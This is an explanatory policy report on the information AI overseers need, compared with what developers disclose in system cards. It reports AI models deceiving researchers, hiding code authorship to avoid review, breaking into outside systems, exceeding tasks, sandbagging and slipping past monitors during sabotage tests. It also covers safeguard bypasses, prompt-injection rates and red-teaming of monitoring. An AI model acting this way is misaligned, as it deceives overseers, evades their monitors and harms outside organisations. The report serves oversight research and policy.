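# What information overseers need to control an AI system, compared with what developers disclose

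## Who oversees AI developers, and through which documents

An AI developer is a company that trains and releases AI models. An overseer is anyone outside the company who has the task of judging its systems or the power to act on them, such as a regulator, a government testing institute or a private evaluator. Much of what overseers know comes from documents that developers write about their own models. The best known is the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards.

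A regulator can have a long, careful system card and still lack the fact it needs to make a decision. In June 2026 the US government had to decide whether a model already in public use could remain available. On 9 June Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that block requests in risky areas such as cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which is more than 300 pages long, describes breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

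Three days later the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this as the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model. A report by Amazon researchers had prompted the order. The researchers had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards through prompting, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

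Whether that justified a suspension depends on whether the bypass gave an attacker anything that other models on the market would not. Answering this requires testing the particular technique on Fable 5 and its rivals, since a general finding that the safeguards are hard to break is not enough. Anthropic ran this test and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the order on 30 June. Most of this account comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specifics of its concern, so there is little to compare the company's account with.

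### The parties and their powers

The developer holds nearly all the information and makes most of the decisions. It chooses what to test, keeps the records, and can delay or withdraw a model at any time. Anthropic ran most of the tests on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in-house, and one of its officers makes the final decision on how a new model changes the company's assessment of risk.

An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its risk claims. For the June release, the evaluators included Andon Labs and METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Evaluators work with whatever the developer lets them see. Anthropic considers their findings when deciding whether to launch, but the evaluators have no power to stop a launch.

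Government institutes do similar work with public money and sometimes with classified knowledge of threats. The UK AI Security Institute tested the new model's cyber abilities and the strength of its safeguards. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce, which issued the June order. These institutes still depend heavily on the developer's goodwill for early access. After the suspension, Anthropic voluntarily promised government partners earlier access to models and safeguards.

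In the European Union, the regulators of general-purpose AI models are the European Commission and its AI Office, which gained enforcement powers over developers on 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes their powers under the EU's AI Act. They may demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They may also fine a developer for giving a false or incomplete answer to a request. Before ordering measures, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

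Members of the public, including customers, journalists and independent researchers, can read what developers publish and try the released product. They can't force a developer to answer, but they can alert someone who can. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool for this purpose. Amazon's researchers, who also had no public authority, set off the June suspension with their report.

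### From observing to acting

Information reaches an overseer through disclosure or access. Disclosure is information the developer gives out, to the public or to a named recipient. Access is an outsider's ability to examine the model, records or staff directly. *Information Flow* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), makes a similar distinction between developers pushing information out and outsiders pulling it from the system. The developer decides what to disclose, but an outsider with access can look for information the developer never thought to mention or preferred not to.

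Access comes in degrees:

- Black-box access means querying a model and reading its outputs, much as a customer does.
- Grey-box access adds a view of some internal values.
- White-box access means full use of the model's internals, including the ability to retrain it.
- Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built the model and how people use it: data, code, internal tests, deployment records.

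An embedded evaluator is an external evaluator who works inside the developer with nearly the same access as an employee. The arrangement is new enough that the AI Office has been asking experts how to run it, through the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop on such evaluations.

A tester's level of access limits what they can find out. For example, a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Anthropic found significant rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 and noted that the model did not always put it into words. The company's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this awareness and observed what changed. A tester who can only send prompts and read replies cannot repeat that experiment.

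Verification is checking that what a developer says is true and complete. Intervention is an act that changes what happens to a system, such as delaying, restricting or withdrawing it. It can be much milder than a ban. For example, Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

These activities form a loop in which the overseer observes, judges, acts, and then observes again to learn whether the action worked. Verification should come before the judgement and again after the action. In the Fable case, the government learned of the Amazon report, judged the risk serious and ordered the suspension. CAISI then tested the old and new safeguards, no later than the day the order was lifted. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both sets extraordinarily strong, but outsiders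 have only Anthropic's word for this.

The EU has acted more slowly than the US, which intervened within three days of a release and reversed itself within three weeks. Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, and that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The EU has spent months gathering information and has not yet ordered anything. Better information early on might have helped the US avoid its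 reversal and the EU act sooner.

### Oversight and control

Lawmakers and engineers often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes them by timing and level. Control is technical or managerial work on the system itself, done before or during its operation to prevent failures. An example is a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to isolate a model during testing. Oversight either looks back at what a system has done, as in an accident review, or takes place at the level of policy and governance. Its purpose is to detect failures, correct them, or give people a reason to prevent future ones.

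The boundary between oversight and control is partly a matter of choice. In Manheim and Homewood's example of a factory line with a human inspector at the end, an analyst may treat the inspector as someone overseeing an automated process, or as one component of a larger process with a built-in control. Manheim and Homewood also class red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points, as oversight, although researchers in the field of "AI control" include it in their own subject. This classification makes sense because finding a weak point does not fix it. Oversight that aims to prevent harm needs a control through which somebody can act on the finding.

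By these definitions, the Department of Commerce oversaw Fable 5 but never controlled it. The department issued an order, and Anthropic disabled the models. Anthropic also built the classifier that helped end the dispute, which was another control. An outside overseer usually influences a model through the developer's controls, so the overseer has to know which controls exist and whether they work. Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as the only requirement shared by all forms of oversight. They add that firms have incentives to hide failures, or at least not to look very hard for them.

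### The documents

The model card is the oldest of the current forms. Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed it in January 2019 as a structured statement of a model's intended uses, measured performance, data and limitations. Researchers at Meta introduced the system card in February 2022 because models seldom work alone. The same image classifier, for instance, might flag harmful posts in one product and help rank what people see in another. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024) describes the origins of both cards and notes that their contents vary with the developer's choices. Developers have since used the term "system card" more loosely. An Anthropic system card, for example, describes one new model, its test results and its safeguards.

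A risk report is a developer's periodic argument, with evidence, that the risk from its models is acceptable. Anthropic says its risk report covers all its models and protections together, while a system card covers one model and how it changes the latest assessment. A safety policy sets out how a developer intends to assess and reduce the most serious risks, and at what level of capability stronger protections become necessary. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, in September 2023.

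An external evaluation report gives an outside evaluator's findings. It may appear under the evaluator's own name or as a section of the developer's system card. Information may be removed at the developer's request before publication (redaction).

| Document | Author | When it appears | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Developer | With a model | Developer |
| System card | Developer | With a major model release | Developer, also after publication |
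| Risk report | Developer | Periodically; at Anthropic every three to six months | Developer, who may redact the public version |
| Safety policy | Developer | At any time, in numbered versions | Developer |
| External evaluation report | External evaluator | Before, at or after release | Evaluator, subject to agreed redactions |

In the announcement of its current policy, excerpted by AI for Less Suffering, Anthropic stated the interval for risk reports and promised external reviewers a text with few or no redactions. According to Anthropic's record of policy updates, since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within the company's governance structure, has been able to request an external review and must approve the reviewers.

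Developers do edit these documents after publishing them. Anthropic issued version 3.2 of its safety policy on 29 April 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). Anthropic also edited the Fable 5 system card. Two days after release, it changed how one safeguard behaved and rewrote the passages about it throughout the card. On 25 June, while both models were suspended, it corrected the summary's rating of alignment risk (the risk of harm from a model acting against its developer's intentions) from "low" to "very low", the rating already given in the body of the card. Anthropic logged these changes openly, but a regulator who had saved only the summary on 9 June would have had the wrong rating for more than two weeks.

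### Before release

Developers have usually been using a model for some time before they publish its system card. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively before its launch, and the company's list of shortcomings in the system card includes an attempt by the model to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Anthropic also judged that a highly capable state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. Postponing the release would not remove that risk, because the weights can be stolen before launch.

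Testing can also cause harm directly. During tests, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and a Claude model attacked three organisations. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such incidents, because it exempts research. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

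Manheim and Homewood reserve the top level of their five-level scale of good practice for developers who publicly document their protections before deploying a system, even internally. A system card published on release day is too late to meet that standard.

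## What an overseer needs to know in order to act

A developer knows far more about its model than any overseer could read, so the overseer has to know what to ask for. The overseer needs different facts to decide whether to delay a release, limit internal deployment, require a safeguard, withdraw a model or open an investigation. Each decision also has its own deadline, after which the facts are no use.

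### Five decisions

Developers sometimes make these decisions themselves. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model, citing safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) repeats the *Wall Street Journal*'s explanation that, in internal tests, the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. The model had no public users who might have noticed these problems, so a regulator who wanted to stop the planned October launch would have needed the test results for that version in September. The regulator would also have needed to know what standard OpenAI was applying.

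| Decision | Facts needed | How detailed | How early | What would make them trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | Dangerous capabilities; behaviour in long unsupervised tasks; what the model adds to those already on the market | Results for each risk, with test methods and failures, for the version due for release | Before release, with time to repeat a test | An outsider repeats the main tests; evidence that the model was not underperforming on purpose |
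| Limit internal deployment | Tasks, permissions and hours of unsupervised work; share of the model's changes that humans review | By task and by system the model can reach | Before wide internal use, then at each major change | Usage logs; interviews with staff; outsiders' attacks on the monitoring |
| Require a safeguard | How the harm would happen; existing protections and how often they fail | The specific attack and its success rate | Before likely attackers get access; again after the fix | Independent attacks on the old and new safeguards |
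| Withdraw a model | Whether harm is under way or likely; whether rival models allow the same harm; whether a narrower fix would do; who depends on the model | One concrete case that others can reproduce | Within hours or days | A second party reproduces the case, on rival models too |
| Open an investigation | A sign that something went wrong, including near misses; which model and which records | A credible outline | As soon as staff notice, before anyone deletes logs | A second source, such as a victim or an employee; original records |

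Overseers need the least evidence to open an investigation, since its purpose is to collect more. To withdraw a product, they need strong evidence quickly, because a mistaken withdrawal takes the product away from everyone who uses it, as the suspension of Fable 5 did in June 2026.

Limiting internal deployment requires the most knowledge of a company's daily work. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are a model's capabilities to cause harm, including covertly, and motive is its inclination to do so. Opportunity is how far the model's permissions and the monitoring around it allow it to cause harm. The same categories apply to employees who might misuse or steal a model.

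An order to limit internal use mostly reduces a model's opportunity to do harm, by removing a permission or adding a human reviewer. A high benchmark score is evidence of means, so it may give the overseer a reason to worry, but it doesn't show which permission to remove. Delaney and colleagues also expect the argument that a model is too weak to do harm to weaken as models improve, while arguments based on controls are most convincing when somebody regularly tests the controls by attacking them. In the long run they expect motive to matter most, though motive is hard to measure because models sometimes fake good behaviour.

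Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a longer list of disclosures and then pick out four to start with:

- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
- how the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public ones
- which safeguards apply to internal models
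- what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and by what method

The share of reviewed changes is especially useful because an overseer could turn it into a requirement. Without review, errors or sabotage in AI-written training code could pass unnoticed into the next model. Charnock and colleagues count any model that does such sensitive work as internally deployed, even if customers can also use it. An overseer who asks only about unreleased models could miss a public one that is helping to train its successor.

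A list of safeguards can show that one is missing, but someone has to attack a safeguard to learn whether it works. According to Charnock and colleagues, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. That exercise also found a number of new weaknesses. The companies didn't know about these flaws, so an accurate description of either monitoring system would probably have omitted them.

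Speed is the main difficulty with withdrawals. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes current oversight as mostly retrospective and reliant on what the regulated firm supplies. It recommends giving human reviewers real-time access to logs, test results and system documentation, with clear routes for escalating a problem and possibly the authority to suspend a system. It also warns that a change in one AI system can affect many firms at once without any single firm seeing the pattern. Disclosure by any one developer would not reveal such a pattern, so somebody has to compare information across companies.

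An overseer can open an investigation on much rougher evidence. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers report actual harm and also near misses, which existing incident databases tend to leave out. A government that receives a report could consult specialists, ask the developer for more information, or commission further tests. Delaney and colleagues likewise want a deliberately low threshold for reporting odd behaviour during internal use, such as a model acquiring resources it had no need for.

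### Reasons to believe a report

An overseer who has to decide within a week often cannot check everything in a report, but some features make the report easier to believe, or at least to challenge. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to present the strongest arguments against their own safety conclusions and to state their uncertainty. They also ask for a technical annex with the prompts, scoring rules and software built around the model for each test, so that others can repeat the tests. If a developer leaves out a category of evidence, it should explain why, because readers otherwise cannot tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment.

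A developer's answers to direct questions can help too. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist". OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). METR also used an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. METR could examine this reasoning directly, but it had to rely on OpenAI to answer the checklist truthfully.

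Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders may be unable to verify a report on internal models, and that a developer could understate the risks. But they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because a written claim can be held against them later. That seems too optimistic for urgent decisions. A false statement discovered a year later may lead to a penalty, but the overseer will already have acted on it.

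### METR's list and who should receive it

On 27 June 2025 METR published *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, a preliminary list of information that would make those risks more visible. METR started from the view that existing disclosure is not enough to identify potential risks. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, a machine-written summary, METR suggested that developers share more about how they train their models and what their internal models can do, including models they have not released.

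Both subjects bear on decisions made before release. Knowing what an internal model can do helps an overseer judge whether staff should be using it widely. Details of training can show whether other evidence is reliable. Delaney and colleagues, for example, want developers to report whether their training methods have made a model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring. If they have, then a monitor finding no problems in that reasoning is weaker evidence of good behaviour.

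METR's options include sharing some information only with government bodies, with external researchers or through trusted intermediaries, rather than making everything public. These options are meant to address METR's concern that disclosure could leak valuable information to competitors. Sixteen companies had already accepted a version of this principle in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, where they promised to share details too sensitive for publication with "trusted actors", including their home governments (quoted in Belfield, 2025, *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*).

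Kolt and colleagues propose that the subject of the information should determine who receives it. Only governments would receive information about upcoming training runs, including the architecture, data and computing power. Information about test results, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that report their own. A government recipient should be able to keep secrets, understand what it reads and judge impartially. It should also have the resources to respond and the legal authority to do so, which many bodies that could keep secrets would lack.

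Some information is dangerous to publish for reasons other than commercial harm to the developer. Delaney and colleagues would describe protections against rogue employees in a confidential annex, since details of the access controls could help an employee get around them. They add that a misbehaving AI system might also read a published report. Charnock and colleagues worry that if a company revealed it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, rivals might feel compelled to do the same. They suggest publishing rounded or normalised figures and giving regulators the exact ones.

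*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on an expert workshop where participants suggested that the structure of a risk model, meaning the steps by which harm might occur, often helps outsiders more than its exact numerical inputs. The numbers are more sensitive and transfer less well to other settings. Participants also favoured sending different threat scenarios to different audiences according to their security clearance or legal mandate.

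METR also worries that developers will have a reason not to look for risks if they must disclose the ones they find. This problem is harder to solve with tiers. Charnock and colleagues repeat the concern about internal governance, where an honest review might reveal embarrassing weaknesses. Confidential reporting reduces the public embarrassment, but the regulator may still object to what it reads. Workshop participants suggested safe harbours, which protect a developer from some legal consequences when it reports a risk before it has a fix. These reduce the legal risk of reporting but don't require developers to run tests. Delaney and colleagues' rule on explaining omissions would help more, because a developer that chose not to look for a risk would have to say so and give a reason.

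### What a test is worth

Disclosure lists can run to dozens of items, and decision theory offers a way to rank them. The value of a piece of information is the expected result of the best act chosen after seeing it, minus the expected result of the best act chosen without it:

V = Eₓ[ maxₐ E(U(a) | x) ] − maxₐ E(U(a))

Here *a* is an act, *U(a)* is how well things turn out if the overseer takes it, *x* is the evidence, and *E* is an average weighted by probability. For each result the test might give, the overseer finds the act with the best expected outcome given that result. The first term is the average of those expected outcomes, weighted by the probability of each result.

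Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it is worth +1 if it is safe and −20 if it is dangerous, and holding it back is worth 0. If 100 of 1,000 such models are dangerous, releasing them all gives 900 − 2,000 = −1,100, or −1.1 per model. Without further evidence, the overseer should therefore hold back every model.

A test that catches 80% of dangerous models and raises no false alarms flags 80 of the 1,000, and the overseer holds those. The overseer releases the other 920, of which 900 are safe and 20 are dangerous. The total is 900 − 400 = 500, or 0.5 per model, which is the value of the test.

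| Expected result per model | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer can hold the model | 0 | 0.5 |
| The developer releases regardless | −1.1 | −1.1 |

If the developer releases the model whatever the result, even an accurate test does not help control the model, though it might still help users take precautions. The power to hold a model back is valuable even without a test, because it raises the expected result from −1.1 to 0.

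OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra affected the outcome because OpenAI was willing to act on the results. A developer's willingness to act can substitute for an overseer's power, but only while the developer remains willing.

The test also has to be accurate enough to change the overseer's decision. With these numbers, a test that catches 55% or less of dangerous models is worth nothing, because the models it passes are still too risky to release and the overseer would still hold every model. A perfect test would be worth 0.9. A test whose accuracy is overstated can be worse than no test. If the developer reports a catch rate of 80% and the true rate is 40%, the overseer will release 60 dangerous models per 1,000 and end up at −0.3. The overseer therefore needs to know the catch rate and has reason to check the figure the developer reports.

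The method is well established in health economics. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) explains how to calculate the value of resolving all uncertainty, of learning one unknown quantity, or of running one particular study. An overseer can apply the second idea without arithmetic by asking, for each item on a disclosure list, whether any plausible answer would change the decision. In June 2026, learning how Fable 5 compared with its rivals clearly could have changed the decision.

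Putting real numbers into the formula is much harder. Jackson and colleagues assume a decision-maker willing to put all outcomes on a common scale. In the UK, the body that advises the health service on which treatments to fund can do this because it values an extra year of healthy life at around £20,000–30,000. The −20 in the example, however, is only an assumption, and people who disagree about how bad an AI disaster would be will disagree about how much testing is worth paying for.

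### When the information arrives

Most testing for the public's benefit takes place before a product goes on sale, which makes sense for cars, toys and medicines because the main danger is to the customer. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that powerful AI is different because merely possessing it or using it inside a company can endanger outsiders. Thieves may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model, or the model may pursue unintended goals, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's computers. Information that arrives after internal deployment is too late to guide the decision to deploy, but it can still guide a decision to stop.

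METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, at the latest. Ideally, they would also forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and would not build models that their protections cannot handle. METR considers testing before release insufficient, though probably necessary.

In 2026 METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside AI companies could plausibly have launched a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge, and plausibly had a motive to do so. The companies were already using these agents when METR assessed them, so its findings could inform later restrictions but not the original decision to use them.

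An overseer may have little time to act. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement on 7 April, as Delaney and colleagues note. It set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment before wide internal use. An outside overseer who wanted a say in whether that use went ahead would have needed to get the results and respond within those 24 hours, unless Anthropic agreed to a longer pause.

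Delaney and colleagues propose that a developer send its regulator a full update within 14 days when a new model or an incident undermines its earlier safety argument, with quarterly reports as a backstop. If the 14 days had started when Mythos Preview became available internally, the update would have been due by 10 March, two weeks into internal use and four weeks before the announcement. Quarterly reports alone could have missed the whole period of internal use before the announcement. Charnock and colleagues similarly ask for a report after any significant change in internal use or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Both proposals would help an overseer limit a deployment already under way, but neither guarantees a chance to prevent one.

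Suppose the overseer in the earlier example allows every release and gets the test results only afterwards, when withdrawing a dangerous model avoids just half the harm. Out of 1,000 models, the 900 safe ones contribute +900, the 80 dangerous ones caught late contribute −800, and the 20 missed contribute −400. The average is −0.3 per model, so an overseer with the power to hold models would do better to hold them all. Releasing first would be better only if withdrawal avoided more than about 69% of the harm. An overseer who can't stop a release but can order a withdrawal should still want the late results, since −0.3 is better than the −1.1 from leaving every model in use.

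Earlier evidence is usually rougher, however. A forecast made before training may be badly wrong, and a test on an unfinished model may not hold for the final one. Chemical regulators face a similar trade-off, and *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs* weighs a toxicity test's duration and cost against the uncertainty it would remove. For AI, how long an overseer can wait depends on how much of the harm a later decision could still prevent. Taking a model offline stops outsiders from misusing it through the developer's service, and ending internal use stops the harm from that use, but METR points out that neither step removes the risk that someone steals the weights.

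## What developers publish, measured against the need

An overseer who has to decide whether to delay a release or restrict internal use will usually start with the model's system card. The card needs to explain how the developer tested the model, which safeguards were on during the tests and how many attempts each test allowed. The overseer also needs to know when internal deployment began, how training might have affected the results, which tests went badly, how uncertain the results are and why the developer reached its conclusion. Recent cards from OpenAI and Anthropic contain much of this, but important gaps include when internal use began and what result would have changed the developer's mind.

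### Two cards from late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it as OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Given the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Like the June pair, they are one model with two levels of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

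Cards this long vary a lot from chapter to chapter, so the table rates particular passages. The OpenAI passages are the safety overview, the sections on training and internal deployment, and the tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The main Anthropic passage describes an exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 for difficult scientific work relevant to biological threats. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most major system cards, quotes the exercise's results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

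| What an overseer needs | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 unless stated |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Given: source of the attacks and scoring rule | Given: two scenarios, with graders scoring the reports |
| Safeguards on or off | Given: off for most tests of harmful requests, on for tests of under-18 protections | Partly given: the version named has looser biology safeguards |
| Number of attempts | Given: results by number of attacks | Given: 16 participants in each scenario |
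| Internal deployment dates | Absent | Given for an earlier model, Mythos Preview |
| Training information | Partly given: a general description | Partly given: a summary much like those for earlier models |
| Failed tests | Partly given: bad results for the released model, none for earlier versions | Given: errors of judgement by the model, operational problems |
| Uncertainty | Given: confidence intervals for some tests, limits in words | Partly given: in words |
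| Reasons for the conclusion | Given: a written threshold and a chapter of capability tests | Partly given: no result named that would have crossed the threshold |

The meaning of a test result can depend entirely on whether the safeguards were on. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's next flagship model before its release on 17 November. In one test, described in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio requested help evading biosecurity screening. Variants with all of OpenAI's production safeguards refused every time. But when OpenAI switched off the separate classifiers that screen for biological content, an early variant rarely refused. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the classifiers.

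Someone who saw only the results with full safeguards could not have known that the early model depended almost entirely on its classifiers. That matters if a thief copies the weights, because the classifiers run separately and the thief could leave them out.

OpenAI discloses in its card that it ran its jailbreak tests without its production safeguards, so the results measure only one layer of protection. If a figure is labeled with the wrong model, readers cannot tell which set of safeguards it reflects. Two days after publishing its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections.

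The number of attempts matters because attackers can keep trying. If each attack independently has the same chance *p* of success, the model resists all of *n* attacks with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. OpenAI reports that resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in one set of tests of whether malicious instructions hidden in outside content, such as a web page, could redirect the model. At the old rate, the chance of resisting 100 such attacks in a row would be about 2%. At the new rate it would be about 81%, but it would fall to about 12% over 1,000 attacks.

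A good attacker learns from each failure, so real attacks are not independent. OpenAI therefore also tested attackers that adapt over several turns of conversation, and reports how often the model resisted every attack for each number of attempts. These figures are more useful to an overseer than an average, because a lone amateur and a well-funded group will make very different numbers of attempts.

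The section on internal deployment is the weakest part of OpenAI's card for someone deciding whether to limit internal use. OpenAI took serious precautions. It encrypted copies of the model, monitored all work in which the model used tools, and gave staff the means to stop that work. It also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use, restricted Astra for an initial period, and paused work that did not comply with the new rules. But the section leaves out when internal use began, how long the restricted period lasted, and how much work OpenAI paused. It mentions coding agents but omits their permissions and the share of their changes that humans review.

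Developers can publish such a date, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview.

Both companies are vague about training. OpenAI describes Astra's data as "diverse datasets" filtered partly to reduce personal information, and says in general terms that the model learns to reason through reinforcement learning. The DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of Anthropic's June models as undisclosed. Mowshowitz found no meaningful difference between the training summary for the November models and earlier summaries.

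An overseer can make most decisions without the full training recipe. It's more important to know whether the tests resembled the training, because a model may do well on familiar situations and badly on new ones. OpenAI is more helpful on this point. It reports that half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker model that it had not used to generate training data. Six days after release, it also explained which alignment tests it had built after training, and how one of them related to the training and to the Hugging Face incident. These details are more useful for judging how far to trust the scores than a list of data sources would be.

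OpenAI discloses some unfavorable results. It found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage that testers had requested. These results all concern the released model. In the section on internal deployment, OpenAI does not disclose whether any earlier version failed the new alignment tests. The early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused, which is the kind of failure that a card limited to the finished model would leave out.

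The reasons for a conclusion are hardest to judge when the developer has not decided in advance what evidence would count against it. In Anthropic's exercise, one scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Thirteen of 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of 16 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model's assessments of novelty were often wrong.

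Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its second threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees but asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He calls such marginal judgements "a function of vibes". If the next model saves 25 days and scores 4 out of 10, an overseer will have no agreed way to tell whether it has reached the threshold.

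The headings in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separate the tests OpenAI used to assess each threshold from those it ran for information only. Readers can at least see which results counted towards the decision, and an overseer could ask OpenAI how different each result would have had to be to change it.

### Google's separate reports

Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, publishes full evaluation results in safety reports and summarises them in model cards. In its November 2025 safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, it explains how it identified scenarios in which the model might help someone cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. It drew on published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement. It calls its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data, and uses them mainly to decide which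 scenarios to address first. This account helps overseers understand how the company thinks about risk.

The short cards for smaller models disclose much less. The limitations section of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, from August 2026, mentions hallucinations, occasional slowness and continuing work on resistance to jailbreaks. It then refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more about limitations and acceptable uses. Cross-references avoid repetition, but readers who rely on them have to check whether each earlier statement still holds for the new model.

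Google's public list also makes it hard to tell whether a card arrived on time. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives one date for each card, which may be the date of publication or of the latest update. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the date is 27 June 2025. Fortune (2025) reported in April 2025 that the model was already available without a card, although Google had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. A spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that the card was "forthcoming", but Google had still not published it a week later. The list does not show this delay. A log of changes, like those in the OpenAI and Anthropic cards, would show it.

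### Indices of transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, is the best-known attempt to measure whether the industry as a whole is becoming more open. It gives developers one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfy. The indicators cover how a company builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it.

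*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the first edition's 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and the use and effects of their models after release.

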